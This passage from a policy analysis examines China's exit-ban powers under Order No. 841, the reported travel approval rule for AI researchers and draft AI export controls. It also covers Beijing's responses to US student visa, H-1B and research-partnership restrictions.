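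That power comes from the National People's Congress' *Exit and Entry Administration Law of the People's Republic of China* (2012), in force since July 2013. Song and Guan summarise Article 12(5) as barring citizens from leaving if State Council departments decide that their departure may endanger national security or interests. The citizen need not have committed a violation. A department that feared losing an engineer's knowledge could probably have used this power long before Order No. 841. The Manus founders' bans came months before the order took effect, so they must have relied on some other authority.

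The order makes the power more specific by naming the Ministry of Commerce and linking exit bans to rules the ministry already enforces. The law firm CMS says in *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026) that this gives officials an "express legal basis" for restricting travel in technology export cases. CMS expects Chinese companies to become more cautious about such exports. The duty to give written reasons also offers some protection to people whose cases fall outside the exceptions.

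Much still depends on how departments use the clause. Article 7 requires the immigration authorities and other departments to write detailed measures for travel agents, but Article 4 has no such requirement for technology bans. Public information about cases may also be scarce, since departments can keep some bans secret even from the people banned.

Shortly before the order took effect, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, said the measures were aimed at those who break the law across borders and would not affect ordinary people travelling for lawful purposes, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026), an Associated Press report. That fits the text of Article 4, but it gives no reassurance to researchers who need approval to travel, because that requirement also applies to people who have done nothing illegal.

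### A conference invitation under each rule

Song and Guan stress that under Order No. 841 officials may not bar people from leaving China solely because of their occupation or employer. Whether someone needs approval to travel reportedly depends on their importance to the country.

| | 2012 law, Article 12(5) | Order No. 841, technology clause | Travel approval requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Departure may endanger national security or interests | Violation that may endanger industrial or technological security | Importance to the country |
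| Normal position | Free to leave unless barred | Free to leave unless barred | Needs approval before going abroad |
| Who decides | State Council departments | Ministry of Commerce and other State Council departments | Unnamed "relevant authorities" |
| Relatives | Only if their own departure poses a danger | Only if they committed a violation themselves | Some spouses and children |
| Evidence | Published law | Published regulation | Anonymous sources |

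Suppose a conference in Canada invites an engineer at a private AI company in Hangzhou to speak. If officials have told her that she needs approval to travel, she must ask before she goes, even if her talk covers only published work. She would need the same approval for a holiday abroad. There are no published criteria for approval, and no published deadline or appeal procedure. If officials have not contacted her, she can probably go, though she may have to report the trip.

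Under Order No. 841, the researcher may leave without asking permission unless a department has decided to bar her. A department can bar her under the technology clause only if she has committed a violation, and a talk about a published paper is unlikely to be one. But if she gave a foreign partner remote access to controlled training software without a licence last year, the Ministry of Commerce could decide that this may have endangered technological security and bar her from leaving. It could do so even if she is a junior employee whom nobody would consider strategically important.

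The trip could also lead to a violation. Song and Guan advise companies to check whether cloud storage, remote access, portable devices or conversation could transfer controlled technology abroad. If the engineer explained an unpublished, controlled method to colleagues over dinner in Canada, she might face a ban after her return. Han Kun's lawyers therefore recommend that key technical staff confirm before they travel what they may discuss, and keep a record of that check.

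It is unclear what would happen if she needed approval but went to the airport without it. Song and Guan explain that travelling without their organisation's permission is generally an internal disciplinary matter for public officials. Border officers can enforce a restriction only after a competent authority has formally imposed it and notified them. If the same holds for private AI staff, officials would need a formal exit ban to stop her at the border, and Article 12(5) of the 2012 law would be the obvious basis. Employers can achieve much the same result by holding staff passports, as High-Flyer reportedly did.

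### How new export controls could widen the order

Article 4 relies on other regulations to define a violation and lists no technologies itself. Beijing can therefore expose more people to exit bans by placing controls on more technologies, without changing Order No. 841.

On 16 October 2026, China proposed draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas. Under these rules, an engineer would need a licence to install such a model at a foreign subsidiary. If she did so without one, a government department could bar her from leaving China if it saw a possible security risk.

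The draft exempts technology already made public in papers or open-source releases, which would protect most conference talks but leave unpublished work more exposed. It also does not cover foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites, apps or programming interfaces, and the Ministry of Commerce said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. ChinaTalk reported that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until a final list takes effect, so failure to register might already count as a violation.

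Outbound investment rules, in force since 1 July 2026, apply to staff more directly. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, they restrict sending technical staff abroad, giving technical guidance across borders and arranging overseas training when these relate to prohibited exports. A company could therefore break the rules by posting engineers to a foreign office, even if it exports no software.

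### Do the curbs keep talent in China?

Beijing's strongest reason for the curbs is probably the risk of losing people. Meta's purchase of Manus would have given an American company a whole team with Chinese roots. Researchers who settle abroad also tend to stay, as the Carnegie study of Chinese researchers in the United States found. But those researchers had moved to study or work, and few who attend a week-long conference will emigrate as a result.

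There is less evidence of leaks. Neither Timsina's account nor Bloomberg's May report describes a researcher who gave away secrets on a foreign trip. People can also pass on secrets by email or video call without leaving China. DeepSeek publishes its models and describes its methods in papers, so foreigners can already read much of what its staff know. But unpublished know-how, such as which training methods failed, is valuable to competitors, and a researcher may reveal it in casual conversation.

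Meng's detention shows that the risk of arrest abroad is real, but it is a single case, and she was a senior executive at a company in a long dispute with Washington. Her case supports warning the heads of prominent companies about travel to the United States and countries that might extradite them, but it is a much weaker reason to require approval for travel to every foreign country.

Critics argue that the curbs will drive talent away. Bloomberg suggested in May that they could make it harder for Chinese AI firms to recruit and keep staff, and that ambitious engineers might have to choose earlier in their careers between staying and going abroad. Engineers who are still unknown can leave freely but may lose that freedom if they become successful, which gives those who want an international career a reason to go while they still can. Earlier in May, before Bloomberg reported the approval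 requirement, Damien Ma, director of Carnegie China, told the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao that "carrots are more important than sticks" in keeping talent (quoted in Nusca, 2026, *China restricts travel for top AI talent*).

Travel curbs may affect returnees more than home-trained researchers, because many returnees have friends, property or relatives abroad. The money and laboratory that a talent programme offers may not make up for having to ask permission to visit family. Distrust of the political climate was already keeping some chip specialists away in 2023, according to two of Reuters' sources.

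The available figures on researchers' movements are too old to settle the argument, since the Carnegie sample and the CNN tally both end in 2025. Both sides could also be right, because the curbs may keep today's leading researchers in China while encouraging younger ones to leave. An early sign of harm would be more new Chinese AI graduates going abroad or fewer experienced researchers coming back.

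The reported extension of the rule to families suggests that Beijing's main worry is emigration. A spouse who does not work in AI has few secrets to leak, but a researcher whose spouse and children remain in China is more likely to come home. The same rule could deter researchers whose children attend school abroad from returning to China, since the whole family might need permission to leave again.

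## How does Beijing answer US visa restrictions?

Chinese officials have objected to most of the US measures aimed at Chinese students and researchers since 2020. They have lodged protests and, more rarely, warned students about going to the United States, but Beijing does not appear to have retaliated over students. Its threats of countermeasures in 2026 concerned journalists and research institutions.

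### Graduate students from military-linked universities

On 29 May 2020, President Trump issued Proclamation 10043, which barred Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the United States if they had past or present ties to institutions that supported "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military users. In the proclamation, *Suspension of Entry as Nonimmigrants of Certain Students and Researchers* (Executive Office of the President, 2020), Trump accused China of a "wide-ranging and heavily resourced campaign" to acquire American technology, partly for its armed forces. Press reports estimated that the ban would affect 3,000 to 5,000 people. The proclamation did not name any universities, so students had to guess whether theirs was covered.

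*Assessing Chinese Reactions to New U.S. Visa Policies* (Weinstein and Peterson, 2020), a CSET review of the first two weeks of reactions, found the official response critical but "relatively muted". Foreign ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian attacked the measure at three press conferences. The education ministry commented only on 12 June, in answer to a question, and the Chinese embassy in Washington issued no statement.

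Miao Lu, co-founder of the Center for China and Globalization, a Chinese think tank, said Washington had linked 13 universities to defence work. She argued that ten of them answered to the education or industry ministry and had no "special connections with the military". That is plausible for Renmin University, which is best known for the social sciences, but much less so for the four of the ten that belong to the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group with long-standing ties to the arms industry.

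### The 2025 plan to revoke student visas

In May 2025 the Trump administration revoked Harvard's right to enrol international students, about a fifth of whom were Chinese, and accused the university of coordinating with the Chinese Communist Party. Mao Ning, another foreign ministry spokesperson, replied that China opposed "politicizing education cooperation" and would protect its students' rights, according to the ministry's transcript of 23 May.

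Five days later Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a much broader plan to "aggressively" revoke the visas of Chinese students, including those with Communist Party connections and those in "critical fields". More than 270,000 Chinese students were in the United States in the 2023–24 academic year, about a quarter of all its foreign students, according to the Associated Press report *Anxious Chinese students are scrambling* (Fu, Leung and Wu, 2025). China lodged a formal protest, known in diplomacy as "solemn representations" (Zhao, 2025, *China condemns US plans to revoke Chinese student visas*).

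A Bloomberg reporter asked Mao whether Beijing would retaliate, and later whether the dispute would affect trade. In the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' transcript of 29 May 2025, she condemns the plan but answers neither question, saying only that she hopes Washington will "do more constructive things". She may have been cautious because further trade talks were expected.

### The H-1B fee and the four-year limit

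In September 2025 the Trump administration set a $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas, which American employers use to hire skilled foreigners. Chinese citizens held about 46,600 of these visas, or 11.7%, while Indians held nearly 71%, according to Outlook Business' *China's K-Visa to Take Effect From Oct 1*. Reuters asked the foreign ministry how the fee would affect Chinese technology workers and what China was doing to attract foreign talent. Spokesman Guo Jiakun replied, "we have no comment on the U.S.'s visa policy", and invited talented people from around the world to come to China, according to the ministry's transcript of 22 September 2025. China's K visa for young foreign scientists was due to start on 1 October.

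On 16 July 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security announced that student and exchange visas would last no more than four years, though American doctorates often take longer. The same package shortened the stays of foreign journalists. *China hints at retaliation after US tightens student and journalist visa rules* (Chen, 2026) reports that a Chinese student planning a computer science doctorate said the rule left him with a dilemma.

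Beijing's threat of "reciprocal countermeasures" concerned journalists, though Chen's report presents it as a response to the whole package. In the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' transcript of 17 July 2026, the question mentions only journalists, and spokesman Lin Jian makes the threat after complaining that Washington has broken a 2021 agreement on media. The Paper (2026), a Chinese news site, reports that the question also covered students, but its version also has Lin demanding only that Washington withdraw its policy on Chinese journalists. Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to protect lawful rights, interests of Chinese journalists* (2026) likewise links the threat to press visas. The closest Lin came to defending students was a general remark that restricting people-to-people exchanges served nobody's interest.

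### US universities' ties with Chinese institutions

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, keeps a list of foreign institutions that it considers a security risk, known as the 1286 list after a section of the 2019 defence act. Since fiscal year 2026, American universities may not spend the department's money on fundamental research that involves a listed institution, its equipment or anyone affiliated with it, according to UNC Charlotte's *Faculty researchers encouraged to review updated federal research restrictions*. In its *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286*, the department also warns researchers that such collaborations may harm their chances of getting other federal funding.

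In July 2026 the Department of War added Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong, two of China's leading civilian universities, to its blacklist, extending it beyond military-linked institutions (Frontado, *Pentagon expands blacklist to include China's top civilian universities*, 2026). The list now has 130 institutions, 88 of them Chinese. In August the department ordered 30 American universities to review their foreign partnerships within two weeks (Times Higher Education, *Threat to US-China partnerships 'damaging for both'*, 2026).

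The department announced on 19 October that all 30 universities had dealt with the relationships it had identified. They had taken more than 80 "termination-related actions", some against institutions that were not on the list, according to *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026).

China's Ministry of Commerce replied both times. In July it expressed "strong dissatisfaction and firm opposition" and promised "necessary measures" to protect Chinese institutions, according to China Daily's *US urged to end research cooperation curbs* (2026). In October it promised "necessary steps" and accused Washington of coercing American institutions into "taking sides", according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop discriminatory measures against Chinese research institutions* (2026). The ministry did not specify the measures either time.

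### Chinese nationals in American laboratories

In June 2026 the Republican senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee urged the energy secretary to limit Chinese citizens' access to the US national laboratories. *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (2026) cites Energy Department figures of more than 5,000 visits by Chinese nationals in fiscal year 2025. The senators have introduced the GATE Act, and a House version followed on 13 August, according to AIP's *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2026* (2026). Beijing does not seem to have replied officially to either bill.

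The closest official reply on AI was about companies rather than visas. In 2026 the White House accused Chinese firms of exploiting American AI models. Guo called the claims groundless and urged Washington to "do more to promote scientific and technological exchange", according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*.

### What Beijing argues

Chinese officials repeat four arguments. The table quotes them from the ministries' transcripts, Weinstein and Peterson's translations, Xinhua's October 2026 report and its *China denounces US visa restrictions on Chinese students* (2020).

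| US measure | Discrimination | Security as a pretext | Harm to exchanges | Damage to the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proclamation 10043, 2020 | "racial discrimination" | "abused concept of national security" | "stigmatization of normal overseas exchanges" | Contradicts US claims of openness |
| Visa revocations, May 2025 | "politically motivated and discriminatory" | "ideology and national security as pretext" | "disrupts people-to-people exchanges" | Hurts US "image and reputation" |
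| H-1B fee, September 2025 | No comment | No comment | No comment | No comment |
| Visa limits, July 2026 | "discriminatory country-specific action" (on journalists) | Not raised | Serves no party's interest | Not raised |
| University ties, October 2026 | "discriminatory and restrictive measures" | "overstretching the concept of national security" | Undermines "normal scientific cooperation" | Undermines US scientific progress |

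The charge of discrimination is partly right about Proclamation 10043, which applied only to people from China. But the proclamation selected them by institution, so calling it "racial" is an overstatement. The H-1B fee applied to every nationality, which is probably why the ministry did not criticize it.

Beijing's complaint about national security has become more convincing as the American measures have widened. A ban on people from military-linked institutions has an obvious security purpose, but it is harder to see one in ending partnerships with institutions that are not on the Pentagon's list. Still, China's commerce ministry calls the American accusations groundless without discussing what military research any listed university does.

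The fourth argument has changed. In 2020 and 2025 officials mostly said Washington was damaging its reputation, but the commerce ministry now says it is damaging American science. State media make the same case. China Daily's *Pentagon list threatens US science edge* (2026) quotes experts who expect substantial harm to US research. Beijing has an interest in saying so, but the argument is sound for AI, because most leading Chinese researchers who were in the United States in 2019 stayed there.

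### Warnings and retaliation

The education ministry's study-abroad alerts are Beijing's main step that directly affects students. In 2019 the ministry warned of rising refusal rates and shorter visas. It issued another alert on 9 April 2025, after Ohio passed a higher education bill that restricted exchanges with Chinese institutions, according to China Daily's *Beijing issues study abroad alert over US restrictions on exchanges* (2025). The ministry told students to assess the risks before choosing "relevant US states", in the words of Global Times' *China issues study abroad alert* (2025). The tourism ministry issued its own alert that evening, during a tariff dispute, according to Cheng's *Outlook on Sino-US travel, education exchanges gloomy* (2025).

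The Ohio alert warned students but did not forbid them to go. The PIE News' *China issues US study abroad warning* (2025) describes it as "moderately phrased", and the head of a Chinese association of education agents told the outlet that the alert was not directly about students going abroad. Zou's *China issues alert for students going to study in the Philippines* (2025) describes such alerts as rare. Zou's article, written in July 2025, mentions the Ohio alert but none about Rubio's plan, which threatened far more students.

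Beijing has retaliated readily in other disputes. In 2020 Washington designated five Chinese media organisations as foreign missions, and Beijing responded with demands on American media "in the spirit of reciprocity", according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' transcript of 1 July 2020. A month after Proclamation 10043, Beijing announced visa restrictions on Americans over Hong Kong in response to similar US restrictions on Chinese officials, according to Xinhua's *China to impose visa restrictions on U.S. individuals* (2020). Restricting students would give Beijing less leverage, because far fewer Americans study in China than Chinese study in the United States. Expelling American students would also weaken Beijing's claim to be the more open country.

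### Do the restrictions hurt China or help it?

Several Chinese scholars accept the official case for open exchange. Zhou Mi, of a research institute under the commerce ministry, told China Daily that the longer Pentagon list would "deal a blow to global innovation" and make partnerships harder to sustain. Cai Qingfeng, an economist at Xiamen University, said the two countries should reject zero-sum thinking. In 2020 Miao argued against politicising academic exchange and proposed talks with American academics.

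Others see an advantage for China. Hong Kong's leader, John Lee, told lawmakers the day after Rubio's announcement that the city would welcome students facing unfair treatment in the United States, and called this "an opportunity for Hong Kong". Zhang Qi, a postdoctoral researcher in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the change could be good for China's development because more talented people might stay at its top institutions. Guo's answer on the H-1B fee was similar, though he did not say that American restrictions helped China.

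The effect of US visa restrictions on China's supply of talent depends on whom they target. If Washington revokes the visa of someone who has just finished a doctorate, China may gain a trained researcher. If it turns away a new student, that student may stay in China without the American training that Chinese recruitment programmes have long sought, or may go to a third country. In 2020 Chinese commentators expected students to choose Europe, Australia or Japan, and in 2025 a Hong Kong consultant was helping students with American offers apply mainly to Britain and Australia. Among returnees with doctorates, the share who had studied in the United States fell from 25% in 2020 to 14.54% in 2023, according to *Fewer Chinese studying in US due to rising tensions* (Zhao, 2025). The pandemic may account for some of that fall.

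Beijing seems to want access to American science and also to recruit the people whom Washington drives away. It has protested when American universities end joint projects, because losing a partnership reduces China's access to American research and sends few people home. It has not criticised the H-1B fee, although the fee makes it harder for Chinese engineers, among others, to work in America. Neither principled opposition to the restrictions nor simple approval of them would explain both responses.

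### Is Beijing inconsistent?

In February 2025 Chinese officials were reportedly telling AI leaders to avoid the United States. In May the foreign ministry accused Washington of disrupting exchanges between the two peoples. Beijing has since tightened its own limits through the reported travel approval requirement and Order No. 841.

China has shown other signs of becoming more guarded. Experts cited in *White House warning takes 'binary view of China research threat'* (Times Higher Education, 2025) said China was now more concerned with protecting its own research than with prying into other countries'. *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026) reports that Chinese technology firms refused to meet visiting advisers to the US Congress in July 2026. Observers saw this as a sign of Beijing's new approach to technology diplomacy. The firms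 may have had their own reasons, since the visitors arrived just as Washington was accusing Moonshot AI of misusing an American company's models.

Beijing's best defence of its travel curbs is that keeping citizens in differs from keeping foreigners out. A state that trains an engineer and gives her access to secrets can claim some say over where she takes them. Restricting her travel does not single out any foreign nation for worse treatment, so the curbs do not undercut Beijing's complaint that Washington discriminates against Chinese people.

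Beijing's own travel curbs undercut its other complaints. If an AI researcher cannot attend a conference in California, the academic exchange is lost whichever government stopped her. Beijing also accuses Washington of stretching the concept of national security too far, yet China's curbs reportedly extend to some researchers' holidays and families.

International human rights law also treats limits on leaving a country as more serious than limits on entering one. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own, but no general right to enter a foreign one. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which China has signed but not ratified, lets states restrict departures to protect national security, provided the restriction is set out in law. Order No. 841 may meet that condition, but the unpublished travel approval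 requirement probably does not.
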